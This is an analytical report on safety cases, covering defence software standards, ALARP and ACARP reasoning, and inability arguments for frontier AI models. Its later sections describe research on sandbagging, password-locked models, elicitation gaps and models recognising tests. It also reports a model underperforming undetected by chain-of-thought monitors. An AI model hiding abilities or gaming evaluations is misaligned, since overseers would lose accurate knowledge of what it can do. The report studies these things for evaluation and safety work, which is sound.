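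BAE Systems, which manufactured the Nimrod, prepared the aircraft's safety case for the MOD between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved generally assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230.

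The service record was also weaker evidence than people assumed. Even if the fleet had gone 30 years without a fire of this kind, that would show, with 95% confidence, only that such fires happened less than once every ten years on average. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been taken as a warning.

The burst duct was counter-evidence, and neither the MOD nor its contractors investigated it fully. The requirement to investigate data that may refute a safety case came too late for the Nimrod, since it appeared in Issue 4, in 2007. Such a requirement can still fail, because someone who already believes that an aircraft is safe will tend to treat a burst duct as a maintenance problem. The MOD accepted the Nimrod safety case, which shows the weakness of using acceptance as the test of evidence. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety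 cases "risk cases" to direct attention to what might go wrong.

### The return of 00-55

The guidance people had expected from 00-56 "proved elusive", in Jolliffe's words, and suppliers kept downloading the obsolete 00-55, which the MOD decided to reissue. *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), from the MOD's procurement arm, DE&S, announced an interim version for *programmable elements*, meaning software and chips that a developer can customise.

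The new 00-55 doesn't bring back compulsory formal methods. It sets objectives and lets the supplier meet them with an existing civil standard, such as IEC 61508 or the aviation standard DO-178. In 2015 there were five objectives:

- Define safety requirements that address the software's part in each hazard.
- Preserve them as engineers break them down into detailed requirements.
- Show that the software meets them.
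- Identify and mitigate the effects of unintended behaviour.
- Have confidence in all this in proportion to the software's contribution to the risk.

The current version, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021), has a sixth objective covering software that adapts its own behaviour.

The Ministry of Defence's *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), a code of practice for weapons and explosives, says that testing can reveal bugs but can't show that there are none, and calls a rigorous development process the "only viable method" of mitigating the hazards they cause. That goes too far, because the hoist's backup brake reduces the danger from the controller's bugs however the developers wrote the program. Relying on a rigorous process also has the problem that Habli and colleagues identified in IEC 61508, because such a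 process doesn't establish a failure rate.

The code is more convincing about contracts. Before signing one, the supplier and the accountable person should agree which civil standard to use and how much evidence the supplier will provide. According to the code, people overlook these two requirements most often, and evidence agreed later is likely to be poor or missing. The Chinook contract had gone wrong in much the same way 31 years earlier. An expert body independent of the designer must then check the software against 00-55 and the chosen standard.

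### AI that nobody can fully test

The Ministry of Defence's main rules on AI are in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). They cover systems ranging from target recognition to language models in human resources, but exclude low-risk office tools. JSP 936 doesn't replace the ALARP duty, and safety-related AI must still comply with Defence Standards 00-56 and 00-55 where they apply. According to its cover note, many supporting tools don't exist yet and the document is an "aiming point".

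JSP 936 assumes that AI will sometimes be wrong, and accepts that nobody can guarantee error-free behaviour even within a system's *operational design domain*, the conditions for which its developers designed it. In a machine-learning system, engineers also usually cannot trace each requirement to a piece of code, which removes one of the four parts of the software argument that Menon, Hawkins and colleagues describe.

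For a high-risk system, officials should first record why they chose AI over an existing technology. If they go ahead, they must limit where or when the system operates, or which functions it performs, so that they can estimate the risk better.

Suppose a self-driving supply truck works inside a fenced yard, and a simple cut-off stops it at the gate. If the truck wrongly heads for the gate once a day and the cut-off fails once in 1,000 attempts, the truck gets out about once in three years. If the cut-off fails once in 100,000 attempts, that becomes about once in 270 years. Engineers can test the cut-off and deliberately overestimate how often the truck heads for the gate, without knowing how the AI would behave on a public road. The cut-off doesn't protect people inside the yard, who would need another safeguard.

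Developers must test the AI throughout its domain, including at the edges, and show that it behaves safely on inputs outside that domain. After an update, they must test the old behaviour as well as the new. In service, operators must monitor the system's performance and check whether conditions still match the domain. If the system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must stop using it until the MOD has reviewed it.

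Hostile action makes the operational profile harder to define. A vision system might misread one ordinary image in 10,000, but an enemy who learned which images fool it would show it those images. JSP 936 therefore recommends that risk analyses cover hostile environments as well as harmless ones, which testing on randomly chosen ordinary images can't do.

JSP 936 sets no numerical scale for how dependable a system must be. Confidence in the system has to match how much people rely on it, and the risk owner judges whether the evidence is adequate. Where AI replaces people or older technology, the MOD may accept a "Globally At Least Equivalent" target, which requires the new system to be no worse overall than what it replaces. Testing against this target can be practical. If human planners choose an unsafe route once in 500 plans, about 1,500 realistic plans from the AI without an unsafe route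 would show, with 95% confidence, that it does better.

ALARP requires more than matching the old system. If a cheap extra check would halve the number of unsafe routes, the MOD would have to add it even if the AI already outperformed the planners.

JSP 936 uses the term "assurance risk" for the possibility that the checks on an AI system are inadequate, for example because the system is too complex or its requirements are too vague. The MOD must not adopt AI where this risk is too great. This rule addresses the Chinook problem by requiring the MOD to refuse such a system before buying it. But JSP 936 doesn't specify how much assurance risk is too much, and officials who want the system will be among those deciding. For AI whose ethical risk is severe or critical, the MOD's second permanent under-secretary or, exceptionally, ministers make the decision.

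Suppliers often build on other companies' models and data, and must give compelling reasons why this doesn't undermine confidence in the result. JSP 936 also says that contracts should consider access to the data and algorithms as well as the finished model. It uses "should" for recommended practice and "must" for requirements, so an official could still sign a contract like the one for the Chinooks, without securing access to the material needed to check the system.

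## When is it reasonable to stop gathering evidence?

Officials who accept a safety case have to decide which gaps in the evidence are acceptable. ACARP ("as confident as reasonably practicable") applies the logic of ALARP to this decision. Under it, developers keep gathering evidence until more would add too little to justify its cost.

The idea of pairing ALARP with a second principle about confidence came out of the licensing of Sizewell B, where nobody had said how sure the regulator needed to be about the software. A study group of nuclear safety advisers then discussed the idea, and its report appeared in 1998. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) reported in *Confidence* that regulators still hadn't taken it up. The nuclear regulator did change its own principles, though. As Bishop and colleagues describe, the 2006 edition requires a team independent of the supplier to check the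 finished software and the test programme, and calls for compensating measures if there are weaknesses in how the supplier produced the software.

### Finding and sorting the gaps

The 2009 guidance written for the Ministry of Defence turned ACARP into a procedure. According to Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, an assurance deficit can arise at each step of building a safety argument, whenever developers choose how to word a claim, what to assume or which evidence to offer. For example, the hoist's software must apply the brake within half a second of the motor losing power. Developers who time this on an office computer are assuming that the controller's chip is as fast, and that assumption is a deficit. It also indicates where counter-evidence may exist, because a test on the real chip might show the software applying the brake too late. If another project found its chip slower than its test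 machine, that result would suggest how much the deficit matters.

The developers then judge how the deficit affects the claimed risk. They consider how much the system's safety depends on the claim, and how much the missing information would add to their confidence in it. They use this judgement to put the deficit in one of three classes, modelled on the ALARP bands. The examples are invented.

| Class | What the developers must do | Example from the hoist controller |
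|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Close the gap or change the system, whatever the cost | Nobody knows what the controller does if power returns while a load is hanging |
| Tolerable | Close it unless the cost is out of proportion to the effect of leaving it | Timing tests covered loads only in steps of 100 kg |
| Broadly acceptable | Nothing further | Nobody reviewed the code for a display that can't affect the brake |

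The same gap in evidence can belong to different classes in different systems. A lack of tests outside room temperature may matter little for a hoist in a heated warehouse but a great deal for one on a ship in the Arctic. Developers can in theory express both sides of the comparison in money, but Menon, Hawkins and colleagues think a qualitative judgement will often be more useful.

The guidance's wording is weaker than ALARP's, because it says "out of proportion" where the courts have said "grossly". Read literally, it lets a developer skip a test that costs slightly more than it is worth, although the same developer might have to fit a safeguard costing nearly three times its benefit. The guidance does expect spending to rise with the effect of the deficit. Where the missing evidence concerns a fatal hazard, it would be prudent to apply the gross disproportion test there too.

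Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance*, ask suppliers for two arguments. One explains how the software's contribution to each hazard is controlled, and the other justifies confidence in the first. The confidence required depends on how critical the software is, on a four-level scale. At the "low" level, the remaining uncertainty could lead to a breach of a safety requirement, though not in normal operation. At "high", the supplier must have taken "all reasonably practicable steps", which is effectively ACARP (as confident as reasonably practicable).

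At the top level, "critical", they ask for absolute assurance. Hardly any software could meet this, and Menon, Hawkins and colleagues (Hawkins worked on both papers) say that nobody can normally demonstrate a software safety claim with absolute certainty. But the level depends partly on what other equipment backs up the software, so a designer who can't reach absolute assurance can add a backup. This may move the software down to "high", where a reasonable amount of evidence is enough.

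### Confidence and risk

Running another thousand simulated lifts does not change the controller. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement say that raising confidence in a risk estimate does not change the risk, and Menon, Hawkins and colleagues likewise distinguish ACARP's measures from those that directly reduce risk. A company could therefore spend its whole safety budget on tests without reducing accidents.

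Menon, Bloomfield and Clement add that evidence can change the risk estimate, and therefore what the company ought to do. They give the example of an estimate that becomes narrower and lower after further work. When a company has little confidence in its estimates, they recommend weighing the cost of improving them against the cost of reducing the risk directly.

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright make a stronger claim, that raising confidence does reduce risk in the sense that matters for decisions, which makes ACARP part of ALARP. Their argument depends on the shape of an assessor's beliefs. A pfd can't be less than zero, but it can be far higher than expected, so doubt mostly stretches the distribution upwards. They model this with a log-normal curve, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. If σ measures its spread, then

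log₁₀(average pfd / most likely pfd) = 0.65 σ²

Suppose two assessors both think the most likely pfd is 0.003, in the middle of the SIL 2 range. The first is about 99% sure that it is below 0.01, the upper limit for SIL 2, and has an expected pfd of 0.004. The second is only 67% sure and has an expected pfd of 0.01, on the boundary with SIL 1. Evidence that moved the second assessor to the first one's position would cut the expected number of accidents by more than half, with no change to the software.

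Bloomfield and colleagues also gave 12 safety experts a description of a safety-critical system, followed by several rounds of further information and discussion. Three remained very doubtful. The rest were about 90% confident that the system was in SIL 2 or better, yet the average pfd implied by their beliefs was again 0.01. The experiment was small and covered only one system, but it supports the lopsided curve, and therefore assessors' habit of claiming one level lower than the evidence suggests. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest claiming two levels lower when an argument rests mainly on compliance with a process.

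Testing reduces harm only if somebody would act differently on a bad result, by repairing the program, fitting a safeguard or keeping the system out of service. A pass lowers an assessor's estimate of the risk and a failure raises it, but the expected change is zero because the estimate before the test already averages over both possible results.

Evidence is worth paying for when it could change a decision. For the hoist's old mechanical brake, halving or doubling the failure rate changed neither verdict, so better records would have been a waste of money. For the new controller, estimates of a backup brake's value range from £3.60 to £36,000, so a good test could settle whether to buy it. Backup brakes for all 500 hoists would cost £2.5 million at £5,000 each, so the company should never pay more than that for tests whose only purpose is to find out whether it can do without them.

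### Ashmore's fault tree

Poor estimates can also send effort to the wrong component. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a short paper from the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, shows this with a *fault tree*, a diagram of how failures of parts combine into a failure of the whole. The system has three parts. Software A and mechanical part B back each other up, so both must fail to cause trouble. Part C has no backup. B has a failure probability of 10^-2 and C has one of 10^-5. The system's failure probability is then roughly

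A × B + C

Engineers often avoid assessing A's reliability by entering an implausibly small failure probability. With 10^-31 for A, the pair contributes 10^-33, C accounts for almost all of the risk, and any money for improvement goes to C. But if the evidence supports only 10^-2 for A, the pair contributes 10^-4, ten times as much as C, and the total is 1.1 × 10^-4. Halving C's failure probability would then cut the total by less than 5%, while halving B's would cut it by 45%.

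The company that improved C would have spent money reducing the risk without reducing it to ALARP, because a better measure was available. Ashmore notes that the opposite habit, assuming an extremely high failure rate for the software to be safe, causes similar trouble. If engineers assume that A always fails, the pair appears to contribute 10^-2 and B looks like the obvious thing to improve. If A's true figure is 10^-4, the pair contributes only 10^-6, and the company should have improved C.

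The engineers don't need a precise figure for A. Ashmore says an estimate within a factor of ten is enough for useful decisions. In this tree, the pair and part C matter equally when A is 10^-3, so the engineers only need to know whether A is above or below that value to decide where to start. About 4,600 realistic failure-free demands would give them 99% confidence that it is below 10^-3. Another 40,000 tests wouldn't change where they spend the money.

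For some small programs, testers can try every possible input. Ashmore's laboratory tested a control algorithm already in service at 320 cases a second on each processor core, and the oracle took most of that time. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million possible inputs, and Ashmore estimates that 32 cores could test them all within a day. Such a test needs no operational profile, provided the program keeps no memory between runs. It still depends on the oracle, on test hardware that behaves like the hardware used in service, and on correct requirements.

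### More tests or a separate trip

The chemical vessel used earlier to illustrate integrity levels has a dangerous pressure surge once every five years on average. A relief valve handles nine in ten surges, and a software shutdown system has to catch the rest. The company tolerates one burst in 10,000 years, so the software's pfd can be at most 0.005. In this example, a burst would kill five workers, each death is valued at £2 million, and the plant will run for 25 years. The valve will miss an average of 0.5 surges in that time, so the expected harm is £5 million multiplied by the software's pfd.

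The engineers think there is a 90% chance that the software is sound, with a pfd of 10^-4, and a 10% chance that it has a serious flaw, with a pfd of 0.1. Their average pfd is about 0.01, which is twice the target, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. They therefore can't leave the system as it is, even though they are 90% sure that its software is fifty times better than the target requires.

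They can consider two remedies before the plant starts up. The first is an independent trip, a pressure switch that cuts off the feed through its own sensor and wiring and uses no software. It costs £60,000 and fails once in 100 demands. The second is a test rig that can put the software through 100 realistic surges for £25,000. Sound software has a 99% chance of passing all 100, while flawed software has about a 1 in 38,000 chance.

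| Choice | Average spending | Average harm over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £0 | £50,450 |
| Run the tests but ignore the result | £25,000 | £50,450 |
| Fit the trip at once | £60,000 | £500 |
| Run the tests and fit the trip if any test fails | £31,500 | £950 |

In the second row, the company has spent £25,000 without making anyone safer. There is an 89% chance of a clean run, which would lower the engineers' average pfd to 0.0001, and an 11% chance of a failure, which would raise it to about 0.09. Weighted by these chances, the average is still 0.01.

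The option in the fourth row is the reasonable choice at these prices. Compared with fitting the trip at once, it saves £28,500 on average and leaves about £450 more harm, so the saving is more than 60 times the added harm. After a clean run, the trip would prevent only about £500 of harm, so with a factor of three for workers, the company may decline to fit a trip costing more than about £1,500.

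The answer reverses if the trip is cheaper. At £20,000, it costs less than the tests alone, so the company should fit it without waiting to find out whether the software has a flaw. The break-even price is about £28,000. Once the trip is fitted, the company can also stop testing, because the remaining harm is valued at £500, too little to justify requiring a £25,000 test programme.

The answer also depends on whether the rig can reveal the flaw. If there is a 10% chance that it can't, a clean run lowers the average pfd only to 0.0012, and the company must fit any trip costing less than about £18,000. The trip helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the software. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) explains why software-based parts are especially prone to failing together from one cause, so a pressure switch is a better choice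 here than a second computer.

### When testing isn't practicable

Suppose nobody can build the rig because the chemical reaction is too dangerous to reproduce and too poorly understood to simulate. The company would be right to say that further testing is not reasonably practicable. Ladkin sketched the same defence for a developer in court. ACARP seems to encourage this defence, because the harder a system is to test, the sooner the cost of evidence becomes disproportionate, so the systems that are hardest to test would need the least evidence.

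The three classes are meant to prevent this, because cost counts only when a deficit is tolerable. The vessel's deficit is intolerable. With the engineers' doubt included, the expected burst rate is one in 5,000 years against a target of one in 10,000, so the company must deal with the risk some other way. Menon, Hawkins and colleagues allow a project to continue with a gap it can't close only if measures elsewhere in the system make up for it and everyone responsible for the wider system approves. If there are no such measures, the next step is to change how or where the software will be used, or to end the project. For the vessel, that means fitting the trip at £60,000 or not starting the plant.

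This reply works only if the deficits are sorted correctly, and the people who sort them often want the project to succeed. Someone who already believed the Nimrod was safe could have called the hazards left open in its safety case broadly acceptable. The guidance advises developers to ask experts when they can't judge a deficit, but at Sizewell the experts couldn't agree.

A calculation can make the sorting harder to manipulate. The engineers could use Bishop and colleagues' formula to find the worst-case pfd consistent with their doubt. If they will say only that they are 90% sure the pfd is below 10^-4, the worst case is a pfd of 0.1, or one burst in 500 years, which is clearly not broadly acceptable. With the trip fitted, the worst case is one burst in 50,000 years, which meets the target without any new evidence about the software. If the rig did exist, 100 failure-free tests would reduce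 the worst-case pfd to about 0.0005, so the company could still refuse the £60,000 trip.

A formula for when to stop testing can't account for doubts that nobody has raised. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, propose judging an assurance case on four things: whether its logic holds, how probable its claims are, how well it withstands counterarguments, and what risks remain. A developer who wants to stop testing because of the cost should at least have to address the last two, by providing a list of the remaining doubts and a record of someone trying to show that they are more serious than they appear.

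Evidence gathering can resume once a system is in service. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving a system a provisional, lower integrity rating and raising it after successful operation, as long as the risk analysis includes the extra danger in the early years. This suits a system that has to act every day, but the vessel's software has to act only about once in 50 years, when the relief valve fails to stop a surge. It would need 5,000 years of service to match 100 tests on the rig.

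## How do developers argue that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability?

The engineers at the chemical plant feared one event, a pressure surge that their software would miss, and they could simulate surges on a rig. The developer of a general-purpose AI model may have to show something much broader, for example that the model can't help an amateur break into a power company's computers. The usual evidence comes from *capability evaluations*, in which evaluators try to get the model to do the dangerous thing or a harmless stand-in for it. If the model fails, the developer can make an *inability argument*, that the model is safe enough because it couldn't do the dangerous thing even without safeguards.

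An inability argument relies on a model failing tests of a dangerous capability, whereas the case for safety-critical software relies on the software passing its tests. A shutdown program that handles 4,600 simulated emergencies is clearly able to handle them. But a model that fails 4,600 hacking tasks may be incapable of them, or the evaluators may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. *Capability elicitation* is the effort to get a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's test performance and what it could do with better elicitation. An inability argument needs evidence that this gap is small.

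*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) observed that developers of the most capable models mostly relied on inability arguments, which claim that a model lacks the capability to cause harm, often without spelling them out. A developer can instead argue that safeguards would stop the model from causing harm (a *control* argument) or that the model would behave well even though it could cause harm (a *trustworthiness* argument). Goemans and colleagues chose an inability argument for their template because it is the simplest and best understood of the three. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument in which the developer names several capabilities as red lines and offers evidence that the model crosses none of them.

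### From a feared attack to a test score

Goemans and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote out the argument in full for one capability, hacking. They start from the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. They also list *defeaters*, reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

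They state the main claim in words because they don't think anyone can reliably measure an AI model against a numerical risk limit. Putting test scores next to such a limit would suggest more rigour than exists. They also assume somebody else has already decided how much risk is acceptable, given the model's benefits. The template therefore doesn't compare the cost of a further safeguard with the risk it would remove, which an ALARP argument must do.

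The developer first separates conventional attacks from novel ones. Nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the developer instead promises to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case when something new appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues admit that harm could spread faster than the developer can respond, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw its own product. A developer can't withdraw a model that it has published for anyone to download.

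For conventional attacks, the developer writes a set of *risk models*, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person without technical expertise uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the AI can't raise this person to the level of the next attacker up, a "cybersecurity apprentice". The developer needs to test only the easiest risk models, because an AI that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that AI models find tasks difficult in roughly the same order as people do. The list of attacks may also be incomplete because governments keep some methods secret, so Goemans and colleagues suggest asking national cybersecurity authorities for help.

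Evaluators can't test the model on a real power grid, so they choose *proxy tasks*, which are safe to run and should predict how well the model would perform in a real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. Evaluators can mark these automatically by checking the string. One set of challenges tests the ability to find flaws and another tests the ability to exploit them.

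To interpret the scores, evaluators need to know how well people do on the same challenges using only internet search. Suppose, for illustration, that non-experts solve 10% of the challenges and apprentices solve 40%. The developer then has to show that both the AI alone and a non-expert using it score below 40%.

The people in such experiments may try less hard than a real criminal would. Low effort from the apprentices would make the 40% threshold too low, which errs on the side of caution, but low effort from the non-experts would make the AI's help look less useful than it is, which is dangerous. Goemans and colleagues also worry that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks that the model does badly, and that scoring skills separately might miss what a model can do by combining them. They recommend that outsiders check the choice of tasks and thresholds.

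The evaluators then choose the settings in which to run the tasks. In a *human uplift* experiment, people work on the tasks while chatting with the AI. This directly measures how much the AI helps, but it is expensive and hard to do well. In an automated evaluation, the model works as an agent, running commands and reacting to the results, sometimes with hints from a person. Goemans and colleagues also want automated tests because a moderately skilled attacker could build an agent that hacks better than they could by chatting with the model.

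The test result is the most specific claim in the template. In the invented example, this might be that the model, working as an agent, solved 15% of the challenges. The developer can add an independent review or a second analysis to rule out mistakes in running the tests or interpreting the scores.

### Did the evaluators try hard enough?

A score of 15% supports the inability claim only if it reflects the best the model can do. Goemans and colleagues consider two ways the score could understate the model's ability. The evaluators may have made too little effort, or the model may have been *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming on the test).

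How hard developers should try to draw out a model's abilities depends on the attacker in the risk model. Modest effort may be enough if the attacker is an amateur, but a hostile government calls for the best known methods. These include giving the model a web browser and other tools, adding software that helps it work through long tasks, and training it further on relevant examples. Evaluators should keep revising this setup on practice tasks until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work brings little improvement, and ideally until no known method would predictably improve the score by much.

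This resembles ACARP, since evaluators stop when more effort would add too little. But a score that has levelled off may show only that the evaluators have run out of ideas. Under the template, evaluators should therefore follow published guidelines, document what they tried, have independent reviewers read the transcripts, and watch public rankings for methods that work on similar models. Even so, people may keep better methods secret, and a government may have better training examples than the evaluators, such as a private database of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold conservatively to allow for this. In the invented example, the developer might act at 25% instead of 40%.

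Their main evidence against sandbagging also comes from further training. If a model was holding back, training it on correct solutions should make it perform well. Goemans and colleagues think a model could resist this training only after a sudden jump in capabilities, so a developer can check that each new model improves on the last at a steady rate. Training can still fail to reveal an ability, for instance if the example solutions use a method that doesn't suit the model.

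The template assumes without evidence that low effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score. It also treats each claim as either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues expect developers to hold each with some degree of confidence. If a safety case rested on eight independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all eight were true would be only 66%. The model might still be harmless if one claim was false, but the argument would no longer show it.

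In its summary of the template, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the AI Security Institute says that the argument is good for models with low enough capabilities, but that confidence in it should fall as results approach the thresholds. It then matters more whether the tasks are realistic, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model is sandbagging. If the threshold is 40%, better elicitation would have to multiply a score of 15% by about 2.7 to reach it, but would only have to raise a score of 36% by about a ninth.

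For hacking, developers can no longer argue that the strongest models lack dangerous capabilities. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for a model released in September, classes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger protections against harmful use, so its safety depends on those protections and on the model's own behaviour. The AI Security Institute expects arguments about safeguards to keep relying on some inability claims, for example that a model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

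### The same model at 70% and 100%

Evaluators learn how large an elicitation gap was only when someone finds a better way to run the model. This has happened several times in 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a test of general reasoning rather than dangerous capabilities. Its puzzle games come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a typical person, and 100% means doing at least as well as that person on every level.

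On 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to *Results*, a list kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. The same model scored 70.3% in the standard setup, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*. The gap was wider for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8% in the standard setup and 97.5% in an adapted one.

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its private reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two setups for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

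| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

An evaluator who had only the standard setup and kept raising the effort from "high" would have seen the score rise by 4.5 points and then by 3.4. Under the template's stopping rule, the model might have seemed close to its limit. A larger budget wouldn't have helped either, because the adapted setup was cheaper at every level of effort. At maximum effort, the adapted setup cost about $17,300 and the standard setup about $26,100.

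ARC Prize had good reason to use the standard setup, which compares models from different companies on equal terms. But an inability argument depends on the best performance that an attacker could get from the model, so the adapted score is the relevant one. In a further experiment, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run its own code, and the model wrote a maze solver and other programs for particular games. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such help. An attacker could have tools too, so a safety case has to cover the combination.

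The gap can be much larger. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, scored 13.33% on the test's public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, raised this to 95.35% without changing the model. Their software makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Some of the improvement may have come from retries, because they reran games that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better score. They could also study the public games while designing the software. OpenAI found a simpler improvement that month, described in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*.

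An elicitation gap this large would undermine the invented hacking example. If better software multiplied the model's 15% by seven, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model would easily pass the apprentices' 40%. An inability argument can therefore become false after release even if the model hasn't changed. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a safety case in established industries covers a system from the start of development until it goes out of service. An AI developer would have to reopen its case whenever somebody published a better way to run the model.

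These results come from real models whose abilities nobody planted, but they don't show that the gaps are as large for dangerous capabilities. The games reward remembering what happened over many moves, which is what the adapted setup helps with. The setup would probably improve scores much less on a test of short questions about dangerous chemicals, but it might help as much with a hacking operation that takes days.

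### Planting an ability and trying to find it

The model was presumably doing its best in the ARC-AGI-3 runs, whereas a sandbagging model performs below its ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes several ways this could happen. A model might conceal an ability for reasons of its own, or a malicious developer might train it to fool evaluators. A developer might also hide a dangerous ability by accident while trying to remove it with further training.

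Evaluators can't measure how good they are at finding hidden abilities in ordinary models, because they don't know which abilities are there. Researchers have therefore hidden abilities on purpose, by training a model to do badly on a test unless the prompt contains a password. The model does well with the password, which shows that it still has the ability. The researchers then try to bring out the ability without the password.

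In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues tested *password-locked* models, which are trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. They found that training such a model on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover its full performance. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues also made models whose abilities were harder to unlock. Better prompts still recovered the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only further training worked on the models that were harder to unlock.

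Taylor and colleagues added a harder problem, which was to tell models that were hiding abilities, or "sandbagging", from those that weren't. One team of three or four people prepared five models. The sandbagging ones had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test when given a password. The honest ones could score no more than five points below the original model on any test, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A second team of the same size then had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the first team had trained them. After a practice game with simple models, the first team made five harder ones for the final game.

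| Stage | What the second team could use | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice game | Reading the model's answers, trying different prompts | 40 person-hours | Missed one of two sandbagging models |
| Final game, phase 1 | Also detectors that read the model's internal signals | 160 person-hours | Classified one of five models correctly |
| Final game, phase 2 | Also further training | 80 person-hours | Classified two of five models correctly |

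In phase 1, the second team missed a sandbagging model and wrongly accused all three honest ones. It relied heavily on the models' answers, and the honest models' odd habits looked like signs of concealment. The first team had trained its sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked natural. The detectors correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but double negatives also triggered them. In phase 2, the second team judged two models correctly, no more than it would have by accusing all five.

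Training was much better at recovering hidden abilities than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

This confusion matters less for an inability argument than the second team's poor results suggest, because the developer needs to know what the model can do, and a low score is equally misleading whether it comes from concealment or a bad prompt. If training on one demonstration brings out the full ability in both cases, the developer can train every model this way and use the higher score. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now.

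This method needs a correct demonstration of the task being tested. Training on other tests didn't recover the hidden abilities, and neither did training the models to stop refusing requests. An evaluator worried about an attack that nobody has carried out has no correct example to train the model on. The tests in the game also had clear right answers, unlike many of the open-ended tasks in a real attack.

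An ability that the researchers have hidden may also be easier to recover than one hidden naturally. They took a model that could already do the task and trained it to do badly, which may leave the ability almost intact and add only a habit that one example can undo. A model with its own reasons for underperforming might adapt to resist training meant to recover the ability. But it might also be easier to catch if it wrote out its plans while reasoning, which the researchers' models had no need to do. Taylor and colleagues mention both possibilities, and say that ten models and one team of evaluators are too few to estimate how often sandbagging would go unnoticed.

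The experiments show that a model can retain an ability that ordinary tests miss, even when skilled people spend 160 person-hours looking for it without training the model further. They don't show how often real models have hidden abilities, or whether one demonstration would bring out an ability that nobody had planted.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that underperforms only on tests must be able to tell a test from ordinary use. According to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes tell when it was being tested. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, couldn't rule out that this ability partly explained why the model seldom deceived anyone in the tests. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but called the behaviour an "urgent sign" that its test scenarios should be more realistic.

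A model that recognises a test of honesty may behave better than usual, which makes the result too reassuring. In a capability test, recognition does no harm if the model still performs as well as it can. But the result could understate the model's capability if the model can recognise the test and has an incentive to underperform.

Models can misjudge tests too. Forkast, a news site, described a sandbagging test by Apollo in which a model tried to game the evaluation. In about 70% of the samples where it tried this, the model was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring, so its tactics didn't work. A model that wanted to hide an ability might therefore reveal it by mistake, but evaluators can hardly rely on such mistakes as models improve.

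In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the leading models were very unlikely to be capable of *sandbagging*, or strategically underperforming on evaluations. Two years later, OpenAI reported in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the model could underperform on evaluations without detection by monitors that read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A developer who used the template for such a model could no longer argue that the model is incapable of sandbagging, and would need new evidence that it isn't doing so.

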